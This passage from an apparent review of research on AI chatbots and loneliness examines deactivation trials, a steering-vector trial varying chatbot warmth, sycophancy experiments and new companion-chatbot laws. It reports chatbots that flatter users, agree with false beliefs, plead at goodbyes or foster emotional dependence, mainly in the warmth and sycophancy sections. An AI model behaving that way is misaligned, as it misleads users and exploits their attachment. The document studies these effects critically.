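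The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness could be explained by changes in social life. They found significant indirect links through both the time people spent socialising and how satisfied they were with it halfway through. This fits their explanation, but they didn't randomize socialising, so people who were already becoming less lonely for another reason might have socialised more and enjoyed it more.

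### How much to trust the deactivation result

This trial couldn't be blind because participants knew whether they had given up ChatGPT for two weeks. They may have expected a digital detox to do them good, and daily questions about how many people they had met gave them a fairly strong hint about the trial's purpose. Dolan (2026) explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the control group gave up AI for a day partly to make the purpose harder to guess. This probably helped a little at the start, but by the second week the control group had been using AI normally for days and must have known they weren't in the detox group. The lack of any clear effect on mood is some evidence against a general demand effect, because people who wanted to confirm that a break from AI is healthy would probably have reported feeling better too.

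The one-day break was also supposed to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but 85.9% of the two-week group completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. The likely reason is pay, since people could earn $80 for giving up AI for two weeks but only $5.71 for giving it up for a day.

Giving up AI would seem to improve people's social lives if people with busy social lives left the control group because the surveys weren't worth their time, while similar people stayed in the group giving up AI for the $80. The analysis compares changes since the start, which removes stable differences between those who left and those who stayed. It doesn't remove the bias if people left because their lives had recently changed, such as by starting to see someone.

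A method called Lee bounds shows how bad this could be. (Fréget and colleagues planned to use it as a check in their trial.) The idea is that some of the people who finished in the better-paid group would have dropped out of the other one. Here that is

(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 = about 14% of them

Researchers don't know which 14% to remove, so they calculate the effect twice, once without the loneliest 14% and once without the least lonely 14%. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, this lowers or raises the average by about 0.25 SD. An effect of −0.10 SD then becomes a range from −0.35 to +0.15 SD, which includes no effect and even a harmful one.

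These limits are pessimistic, because the people who stayed for the money were surely not all the loneliest participants or all the least lonely. Using each person's starting score would also make the limits narrower. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted the results to account for dropout, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured. Dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could.

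Another criticism is that the researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times what they found, but the trial turned out to be more sensitive than that. The published estimate and p-value (0.028) imply a standard error of about 0.045, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 SD. The trial was probably this sensitive because it measured each person several times. The implied 95% interval still runs from −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero.

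The analysis also differs from the one the team preregistered, which would have compared only final scores, adjusted for starting scores. The team reports that the preregistered analysis gives an estimate of similar size in the same direction. However, that analysis uses less data per person, so a similar estimate could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Two weeks after the trial, the group that had given up AI for longer still reported being less lonely than the control group (by 0.16 SD) and spending much less time on AI (by 0.43 SD). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Usage varied so much from person to person that the logs don't contradict the self-reports. Still, it is possible that people who had gone two weeks without AI understated their later use. If so, they may have understated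 their loneliness for the same reason, and there is no log to check that against.

The compliance figures have a similar gap. About 81% of the people in the two-week group who finished the study fully followed the rules, but the extension could detect only activity in their browser and on their ChatGPT account. It would have missed someone who used Gemini on their phone and didn't admit it.

### Starting and stopping are different questions

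Dora Zhao told Dolan that researchers had run many adoption experiments, in which people start using AI, and that her team wanted to study "the effects of sustained usage" instead. Even if starting to use a chatbot raises loneliness by some amount, there is no reason to expect that taking it away would lower loneliness by the same amount.

Ruth, for example, knows nobody in her first month in a new city, so she spends her evenings on a companion app. Two years later, she still does, and she has never got round to joining the choir. The loneliness scores here are invented.

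| When | With the app | Without it | Effect of having the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month in the city | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Two years later, two weeks after stopping | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Two years later, six months after stopping | 2.6 | 2.4 | +0.2 |

A trial that gave Ruth the app in her first month would show a benefit. A two-week deactivation trial would show an even larger one, because she would miss the app and wouldn't have made any friends yet. Only a much longer trial would show that she is better off without it. All three results would be correct answers to different questions. Someone deciding whether to install the app needs the first result. Someone who has used it for two years and is deciding whether to quit needs the third, and the second would badly mislead them.

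A two-week trial can also overstate the benefits of giving up ChatGPT. Participants may enjoy asking colleagues for help at first, and the colleagues may enjoy being asked, but this could wear off for both by the third month.

Adoption and deactivation trials also study different people. An adoption trial needs people who don't already use the technology much, and they will become more unusual as AI spreads. A deactivation trial studies people who tried AI and kept using it, so it leaves out everyone who disliked it and stopped. In the Stanford trial, loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer than among newer users when they gave it up, while the amount of daily use made no difference. This could mean that AI displaces more contact with other people as it becomes part of a routine. It could also reflect the many other differences between early and late adopters, since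 the trial didn't assign when people started using ChatGPT.

People became lonelier when they talked to AI more in the French trial, and less lonely when they stopped using it in the Stanford trial. This agreement makes each result somewhat more believable, though the trials changed different things. The French one added personal conversations, while the Stanford one mostly took away help with work and everyday questions. Neither tested what would happen if everyone's habits changed at once. In the Stanford trial, for example, the friends and colleagues whom participants turned to could still use AI.

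### Taking a companion away

The Stanford trial is a useful template for studying people who use AI for company, but several parts of it would have to change.

The screening would have to change first. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary ChatGPT users, but someone who depends on a companion might refuse even $400, so the rule would exclude the people the trial was meant to study. Researchers could instead ask how much each person would need to be paid, as Fréget and colleagues planned to do for a week without AI, and offer that amount to some of those who ask for a lot. Since they would know each person's price before assigning anyone, they could safely compare the effect on people with high and low prices. The price would also be a measure of dependence, although it partly reflects how much people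 need the money.

A trial that pays people to give up their AI companion should pay its comparison group the same amount. The comparison group could give up something else they use about as much, such as a game or a video service. Both groups would then have to resist a habit and fill the free time, and it would be less obvious which group the researchers expected to improve. This comparison would show whether giving up a companion differs from giving up another pastime. To estimate the whole effect of stopping, the trial would also need a third group that changed nothing and received the same pay for answering the surveys. Researchers should pay for the surveys separately from abstinence, so that people who go back to their companion after four days still report how they feel in week six.

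A browser extension wouldn't be enough, because many people use companion apps on their phones. They could also move to another product, as Soulmate's users did when that app shut down. Researchers would need to block several apps on people's phones and ask what they turned to instead. If half the group spent the time confiding in ChatGPT, the trial would show the effect of switching chatbots.

The company would have to promise that each companion would return with its memories and personality intact. Otherwise the trial would mix the effect of being apart with the fear of losing the companion for good. Reactions to Replika's 2023 update suggest this fear could be overwhelming.

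Two weeks would also be too short. People might be distressed in the first few days because they are emotionally dependent, or simply because they miss something they enjoy. Researchers would learn more by following them for about two months. If people feel awful for a week and then sleep better and see more friends than the comparison group, they were probably better off without the companion, even if they had depended on it. If they are still struggling after two months, the companion may have given them something that nothing else in their lives replaced. The researchers should also ask at the start whether people feel they need the companion to cope. If the dependence questionnaires described earlier are valid, people with high scores should struggle most without it. No one has yet tested the questionnaires this way.

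Taking away an AI companion can harm people who rely on it as their main source of comfort. Researchers would have to exclude people at risk of suicide, check on everyone often during the first week, and let participants return to their companion at any time without losing their pay for the surveys. They could also reduce use gradually. Because of the exclusions, the results would not apply to the people in the greatest danger. For them, it may be more ethical to test extra human support without taking the chatbot away.

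Finding enough people would be hard as well. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, researchers would need about 565 people in each of two groups to finish, assuming that starting and final scores correlate at 0.8. If a fifth of participants dropped out, researchers would need to recruit about 1,400. Less than 2% of Kirk and colleagues' UK sample had used dedicated companion apps, so researchers would have to screen about 70,000 people from a similar population, even if every user they found agreed to take part. Recruitment would be much easier if the trial included people who use ChatGPT for company, or if a companion company invited a random sample of its users.

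## Trials that vary how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can give every participant a chatbot and randomly vary one trait, such as how affectionate or flattering it is. This design suits decisions about product rules better than any other, because it estimates the effect of the trait a rule would change. For example, a law that made companies build less affectionate chatbots would still leave most users with a chatbot, so researchers have to compare two versions of a product to predict the law's effect.

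Varying the chatbot's behavior also makes it easier to keep the groups comparable. Everyone has the same tasks and the same pay, and participants needn't know that other people have a different chatbot. They therefore have less reason to expect a particular result, and dropout rates are less likely to differ between groups. But without a no-chatbot group, the trial can't show whether the better version is better than using no chatbot.

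### Turning warmth up and down

The most detailed trial of this kind is by Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They varied what they call relationship-seeking, a set of behaviours that includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of caring about the user. They did this with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. Developers usually give the chatbot written instructions instead, but it's hard to specify "half as warm" in words, and users can undo the instructions by asking for a different style.

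A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them step by step into a prediction of the next word. The researchers first generated about 16,000 training examples, each with two possible replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They then used an optimization program to find a single list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer had to make the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it had to do the reverse. In the trial, the software applied this formula as the chatbot wrote:

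new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the steering vector is added to the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At λ = 0, the model behaves normally. It is warmest in the trial at 1 and coldest at −1, and at 0.5 it gets half the vector. In simulated conversations where the user demanded a different style midway, the steered model's warmth shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models given written instructions instead shifted by about four points.

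To check that people noticed the difference, the team ran a calibration study in which 297 people rated conversations at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, on scales such as cold to warm and confusing to clear. Perceived warmth rose linearly with the dose, and coherence barely fell. The team dropped the two extreme doses, which had worsened the model's performance on other tests, and kept −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

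The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Raising λ from −1.5 to 1.5 raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% to 88.6%. Similarly, Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, reports that models trained to be warm made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Some of the apparent effect of warmth in this trial could therefore be an effect of sycophancy.

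### What four weeks of warmth did

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people used the same chatbots for only one session, and researchers questioned them again about a month later.

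The table compares the average of the two warm doses with the average of the two cold doses in the four-week trial. All rows except the last two use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval, where published |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | |
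| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 | |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.71 | |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | 0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people gradually found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. Companies often train their models by asking people to compare replies within a single conversation, which would favour warmth for an advantage that mostly disappears within a month.

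More warmth didn't always mean more attachment. The researchers tested this by fitting a curve, which in simplified form is

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³ + error

If only b₁ differed from zero, equal increases in warmth would have equal effects. The squared and cubed terms let the curve bend. With invented values of b₁ = 8, b₂ = −3 and b₃ = −5, a chatbot at λ = 0.5 scores 2.6 points higher than the unmodified one, but a chatbot at λ = 1 scores the same as the unmodified one. Researchers running a trial with only two groups, at λ = 0 and λ = 1, would conclude that warmth has no effect.

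In the real data, attachment and engagement peaked at λ = 0.5. A company that toned down an extremely affectionate companion could therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers also had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak. I would treat the peak's exact location as specific to this model and this bundle of behaviours, and testing five doses can locate it only roughly.

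The goodbye test described earlier gave less clear results. When the researchers announced that they were about to shut down the servers, 44% of participants spent unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot. These participants had reported far more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), so they were probably not just being polite. The share who said goodbye was highest for moderately warm chatbots, but it was also fairly high for the coldest one, and the average difference between warm and cold was not significant. Some people may have been curious about how such a cold chatbot would respond. At λ = −1, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

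The result for emotional health is an unusually informative null. Smaller trials could have missed effects several times larger, whereas this one makes a difference of more than 0.05 SD between warm and cold chatbots unlikely, at least over four weeks of short conversations. The paper's abstract goes further and states that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That claim depends on comparing the four-week trial with the single-session study, and in that comparison people who discussed policy every day did end up with better emotional health. (The paper gives this benefit as 0.09 SD with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. One of those numbers is presumably a misprint, because the estimate should lie in the middle.)

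At the end of the four-week trial, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. This comparison is randomized, but it can't show whether discussing emotional matters slightly harmed emotional health or discussing policy slightly improved it.

The chatbots also discussed moral dilemmas with participants each week, as well as whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those results, which the researchers plan to publish separately, could help show whether a warm chatbot gains influence over several weeks. The shorter persuasion experiments couldn't test this.

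### Does this amount to dependence?

Kirk and colleagues base their case for dependence on the distinction between liking and wanting described earlier. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot each day, and wanting by how much people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four profiles accordingly.

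| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the bottom-left profile "decoupled dependency", because these people seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would fit this profile for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. To get this number, they divided 1 by the difference in risk:

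1 / (share with a warm chatbot − share with a cold chatbot) = 23

The difference is therefore about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot fitted the profile and 21% of people with a cold one. So most people who fitted the profile would probably have done so even if their chatbot had avoided any hint of a relationship.

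The evidence for the difference is also borderline. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether warmth increases the risk, not whether it reduces it. This is defensible when theory clearly predicts the direction, but it halves the p-value. The one-sided p-value was 0.025, so a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The corresponding 95% interval runs from almost no difference to about nine percentage points, or one more person in every 11 or 12. The result is stronger when people who had a warm chatbot and emotional conversations are compared with those who had a cold chatbot and discussed policy, with an estimated difference of one more person in every 11 (p = 0.002).

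Even a real difference might have little to do with wanting. Among people whose liking fell, about 56% reported rising sadness. If that share was the same for warm and cold chatbots, a fall in liking among eight percentage points more people with warm chatbots would be enough to produce the whole 4.3-point difference. This is quite plausible, since the warm chatbots started out more appealing and then lost some of that appeal. The profile would then mostly reflect more people getting bored with warm chatbots.

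The rise in sadness is also hard to interpret. Average sadness rose by 1.92 points a week, but most of the increase came in the final week. A line fitted to four weeks of answers would have that slope if sadness stayed flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points. In the final week, "finished this week" meant that the conversations and the paid work were over for good, rather than paused until Monday as in earlier weeks. It's natural to be sadder about that without having become more dependent, and sadness also rose with the cold chatbots, although somewhat less.

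The method of sorting people probably exaggerates how many had rising sadness. The statistical model pulls each person's trend towards the average, which is sensible with only four answers per person. But because the average was rising, someone whose sadness never changed would usually be counted as rising slightly. The researchers report further checks that account for the size of the trends, but the headline percentages depend only on their direction.

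Sadness also doesn't show dependence without evidence that participants needed the chatbot. The question closest to measuring need asked whether they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. That question made up half of the reliance measure, which warmth raised by only 2.71 points.

Comparing the two studies doesn't settle whether repeated use makes people more attached. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily chats, and stay to the end, may already be fonder of chatbots. Warmth also raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship in the four-week study but had no detectable effect in the single-session study. But the four-week participants answered right after their last conversation and the single-session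 participants answered a month later, so the effect of one session may have faded. Researchers could avoid both problems by recruiting everyone together, randomly assigning the number of sessions, and asking the questions after the same delay.

The trial gives good evidence that warmth makes people sadder when conversations end and more interested in AI companionship, but only weak evidence that it makes them dependent. Some accounts make stronger claims, such as the summary of a talk by Gausen (2025) in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, which describes "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues point out two differences from addiction: very high doses put people off, and the trial found no detectable harm from warmth. A more direct test of wanting would be to leave the chatbots running after the trial, stop paying people, and record who comes back.

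### When the chatbot always takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated flattery more cleanly by giving three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone and style and varying only how each responded to the user's opinions. The sycophantic version affirmed them, the neutral version set out several perspectives, and the challenging version questioned them. GPT-4o tends to flatter people even without instructions, so the researchers used a second language-model pass to remove validating phrases from the neutral version's replies.

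Two preliminary studies suggested why a flattering chatbot might compete with friends. People said they wanted emotional support and reassurance from those close to them much more than from an AI. Yet after discussing a personal problem with one of the chatbots, people rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on emotional support (d = 0.54) and reassurance about their own worth (d = 0.73). In a third study, people who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18).

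The main study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal matters, while a fourth group had no chatbot. Chatbot users generally remained more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask their chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The question was about the chatbot each person was using, so the answers don't show that people became keener on AI in general. The difference appeared early and then persisted, so the results don't show the gradual build-up suggested by the abstract's statement that users "became" nearly as likely to consult the AI.

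People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). The difference is about the same as if one person in five had answered one point lower. Satisfaction was one of many exploratory outcomes, which the researchers had planned to measure but not to use as main tests. Measuring many outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance, so the result needs replication. The researchers found no change in how much time people spent with others (d = −0.03), but with about 340 people per group, they could easily have missed a change of 0.1 SD.

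Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery made other people less satisfying by raising participants' standards. Participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. Another possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot turned participants against whomever they had quarrelled with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers found no increase in blame after a single conversation. That makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but blame could still build up over 12 conversations.

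The no-AI group cannot show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people's social lives worse in absolute terms, because it completed only the first and last surveys and has no weekly satisfaction ratings to compare. The neutral chatbot might instead have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged. Dropout also complicates comparisons with the no-AI group, which lost 10% of its members, compared with 15.7% in the chatbot groups. The published test for unequal dropout appears to cover only the three chatbots, so comparisons between them are safer.

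In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

This is a warning for companies that plan to solve the problem by letting users pick a personality. But each trial conversation had only three exchanges, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions overstate how much they will like a warm chatbot later. A fairer test would let people use each version for a week or more before choosing.

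### From a research chatbot to someone's own companion

Both teams studied chatbots that were new to the participants. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to see such a chatbot the way they see their own companion. The team surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their companions. Then 110 of these users talked once a week to Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that could draw on their earlier sessions, and rated it on the same 22 measures.

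The researchers count 16 of the measures as converging within the four weeks. The table shows how many points lower people rated Study Bot than their own companion on four measures related to dependence.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
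| Expected distress if cut off | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Relationship intensity, in the last row, matters most for studying dependence, and its gap barely narrowed. The researchers count it as converged because the gap had started to narrow, but the gap was still 0.81 points in week 4.

The first two rows don't show that people built a new bond in a month either, because the gaps were already small after one session. People who thought highly of their own companion also thought highly of Study Bot from the start. They may have carried over their expectations, or just their usual way of answering questionnaires. Only 84 of the 110 were left by week 4, so the gaps could also have narrowed because people who disliked Study Bot dropped out.

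Hwang and colleagues also project that most of the converging measures would match completely within a few more sessions. They base this on fitted curves that fall, then rise and keep rising. Three steps beyond the last week or so, the attachment curve would put Study Bot almost three points above people's own companions, which is hard to believe.

A generic chatbot can therefore substitute for a companion in studies of first reactions, but probably not in studies of withdrawal. If so, Kirk and colleagues may have underestimated how strongly people respond to the warmth of a companion they chose themselves.

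*Long-term Measurements* (2026), which compares ways of studying people's use of AI over time, describes lower ecological validity as a drawback of controlling a chatbot's behaviour. In these trials, the drawback arises partly because participants are paid to talk at set times. Someone bored by a companion would normally delete it, and someone captivated by it might talk to it for three hours a night. Fixed sessions of a few minutes prevent both, so the trials could miss the heavy users whom regulators worry about most.

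Assigned topics also change what people talk about. When Shi and colleagues classified conversations from the 28-day ChatGPT trial, 43.1% were about emotional support among people assigned personal topics, compared with 9.6% among people who could discuss anything. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Such situations are useful for testing whether flattery can do harm, but they probably overstate its effect in an average week.

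The models are also a limitation. Steering requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside researchers can steer only openly released models. Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading systems even when the trial ran, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. More capable chatbots might make warmth more convincing, and people might tire of it more slowly. A company could run the same dose-response trial on its current model.

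The effects may not carry over to other countries, since Kirk and colleagues studied UK adults and Ibrahim and colleagues studied Americans. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people sent more messages to a more humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25). In an exploratory analysis, the humanlike design increased trust in some groups, such as Brazilians, but not in others.

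Trials can also measure outcomes that matter in daily life, though these are harder to collect. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) varied only the empathy of an exercise-coaching chatbot and tracked people's step counts for six weeks. Step counts tended to improve more with the empathetic version, but 18 participants dropped out, which the researchers acknowledge as significant attrition.

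None of the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Hwang's teams included anyone under 18, though Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions. The dose-response curve that Kirk's team found in adults could differ for teenagers, who might find an effusive chatbot embarrassing and lose interest sooner, or might become attached at doses that adults find off-putting.

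## What evidence laws and company rules need

The evidence needed depends on the rule. Suppose a legislator wants to ban companion apps from pleading with users who say goodnight. She needs to know whether the pleading keeps people talking longer than they want to, which a company could test within weeks. She doesn't need to know whether companion apps make people lonelier overall, which could take years to find out.

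| Decision | Causal question | Design that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban manipulative farewells | Do they keep people talking longer than they want to, at the cost of sleep? | A/B test that removes them for a random half of users and surveys both halves the next day |
| Limit warmth or sycophancy by default | Would a cooler or less flattering default reduce dependence without removing comfort? | Trial lasting months that randomly assigns several levels |
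| Require break reminders | Do people stop, or do they come back later or switch apps? | A/B test of several intervals, including none, with a survey about sleep and other apps |
| Require reminders that the user is talking to an AI | Do reminders reduce dependence, or just upset people? | A/B test of wording and frequency, with a planned analysis of lonely users |
| Bar minors | What do teenagers do instead, and are they better off? | Comparison of places where the bar starts at different times |
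| Require companies to report harm | Do regulators spot dangerous products sooner, and do more people get help? | Phased introduction, with checks of the reports against hospital and coroners' records |

Chatbot laws start at different times in different places. Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 US states that had passed such laws by June 2026. Researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep, friendships and chatbot use change in states with a new law and in states without one. This comparison would be useful because legislators can't randomly bar half of a state's teenagers from chatbots. It would be weaker if companies applied the strictest state's rules everywhere.

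Reminders are easier to test, and legislators have chosen different intervals. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours telling users that they are not talking to a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). China requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use. California will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. The trials by Fang, Kirk and Ibrahim's teams used conversations of a few minutes, so their results can't be used to choose between these rules.

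It's also unclear what a reminder adds for people who already know they are talking to an AI. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) found that Reddit users described guilt, grief and distress over companions they knew were artificial.

### What the new laws ask for

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

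This number will be very hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. One app recognises 90% of them and makes 9,000 referrals, while the other recognises 30% and makes 3,000. The second app looks safer because it reports fewer referrals, even though it misses more of these users. The reports also can't include the number of users, because the law limits them to the referral count and a description of the company's protocols. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

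In September 2026, California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the duties begin in July 2027. A company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of them, so some companies may bar teenagers even though the law doesn't require it.

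The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering a child excessively. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and cite the benchmarks and research it consulted. But the only thing the law explicitly requires companies to test with children is whether they and their parents can find and use the safety features.

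According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a June 2026 draft would have required companies to consider data from actual use and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Neither requirement is in the enacted law.

The committee's analysis relies heavily on lawsuits, a letter from 42 attorneys general, and OpenAI's own estimates of how many users are in crisis. Its best causal evidence comes from the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but they measured adults' intentions right after a conversation, and the law is about children.

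New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that bans a dozen chatbot features for minors from January 2027, as Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The features banned in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) include flattery, personal opinions, and the use of personal information that a child shared more than 12 hours earlier. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without showing that anyone was harmed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined.

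China's rules apply to adults as well. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists bans on pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence, and using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions. When a user shows signs of over-reliance, the company must display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Companies therefore need a way to detect over-reliance, but as described earlier, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

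Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Keeping a user up for another ten minutes would probably not qualify. To apply the ban, a regulator has to work out what the person would have done without the chatbot, as researchers do in a persuasion experiment.

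In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. The inquiry didn't accuse any of them of breaking the law. To act against an unfair practice, the commission has to show actual or likely injury.

| Rule | What somebody enforcing it has to show |
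|---|---|
| SB 243, private lawsuit | An injury that resulted from a violation |
| Adam's Law, public prosecutor | A violation |
| Adam's Law, lawsuit by a child or parent | Actual harm that resulted from a violation |
| New York's rules for minors | That a company offered a banned feature without establishing that the user was an adult |
| China's rules | Banned conduct, such as inducing emotional dependence |
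| EU ban on manipulation | A distorted decision and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| US ban on unfair practices | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh |

A family that sues under Adam's Law has to show that the violation harmed a particular child, but a randomized trial estimates an average effect. Some American courts apply average effects to individual cases by asking whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. If a feature raises the risk of some harm from 4 to 10 per 100,000 children, then about (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the cases among exposed children are due to it, so it more likely than not caused the harm in any one case. If it raises the risk only from 4 to 6, about 33% of the cases are due to it. A child's own chat history could change that judgment in either direction.

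### The video game precedent

American legislators also have to consider whether a court will strike down their law. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court treated games as protected speech, so California had to show that its restriction was necessary to solve a real problem.

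California relied on psychological studies linking violent games to aggression. The Court found that nearly all showed correlation rather than causation, and that many had serious methodological flaws. California argued that legislators could draw their own conclusions from conflicting studies, but the Court replied that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" when a law restricts speech.

Some studies measured children immediately after they played violent games, and in one, the children were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The Court didn't consider preventing this a compelling reason for a law. Any effects on aggression that the studies found were small and similar to those of other media, including cartoons.

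If courts applied the same standard to chatbots, the surveys and usage logs described earlier would carry little weight. Experiments on loneliness after 15 minutes of conversation would be stronger evidence of causation, but courts could reject them for the same reason as the word puzzle, since a slightly different rating after one session is a minor harm at most. A trial lasting months that measured sleep, schoolwork or friendships would be far more useful to a state defending its law.

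But chatbots may not get the same protection as games. The California committee's staff argue that a developer doesn't choose a chatbot's words the way an author does. They cite a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The judge rejected the company's free speech defence at an early stage, but the case settled, so it produced no authoritative ruling. The Supreme Court also applied a more lenient test in 2025, when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites.

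Some of these rules are probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. New York's ban on personal opinions looks more like a restriction on speech than a limit on push notifications does, because it targets what a chatbot says rather than how the product works. Courts also tend to be more lenient about requirements to give customers a short factual notice.

### What companies test before release

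When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested it. Some companies now test for emotional reliance, mostly by checking how the model responds to a user who seems dependent. A tester gives the model a difficult conversation, and an expert or a second model compares the reply with written rules.

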